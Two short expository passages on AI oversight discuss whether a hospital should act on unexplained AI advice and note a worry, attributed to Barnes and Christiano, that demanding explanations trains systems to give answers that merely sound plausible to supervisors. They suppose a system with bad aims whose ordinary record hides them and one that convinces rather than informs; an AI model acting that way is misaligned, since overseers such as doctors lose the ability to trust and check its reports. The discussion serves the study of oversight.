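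Four extra mistakes are a lot to accept if the system's only faults are ordinary errors, which a hospital can measure from past cases. They may be worth accepting if the system might have bad aims, because its record in ordinary cases would then be a poor guide to the case that mattered most. Refusing to act on unexplained advice does the least harm when doing nothing is safe. A company can usually put off an unexplained plan to reorganise its computer network, but a doctor treating a patient in intensive care can't wait.

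If overseers accept only answers that come with an explanation, training will favour explanations that overseers accept. Barnes and Christiano worry that, where nobody knows the right answer, this tends to reward "the answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors". Requiring explanations therefore protects an overseer, such as a doctor, only if she can tell a complete explanation from a simpler one that merely convinces her.
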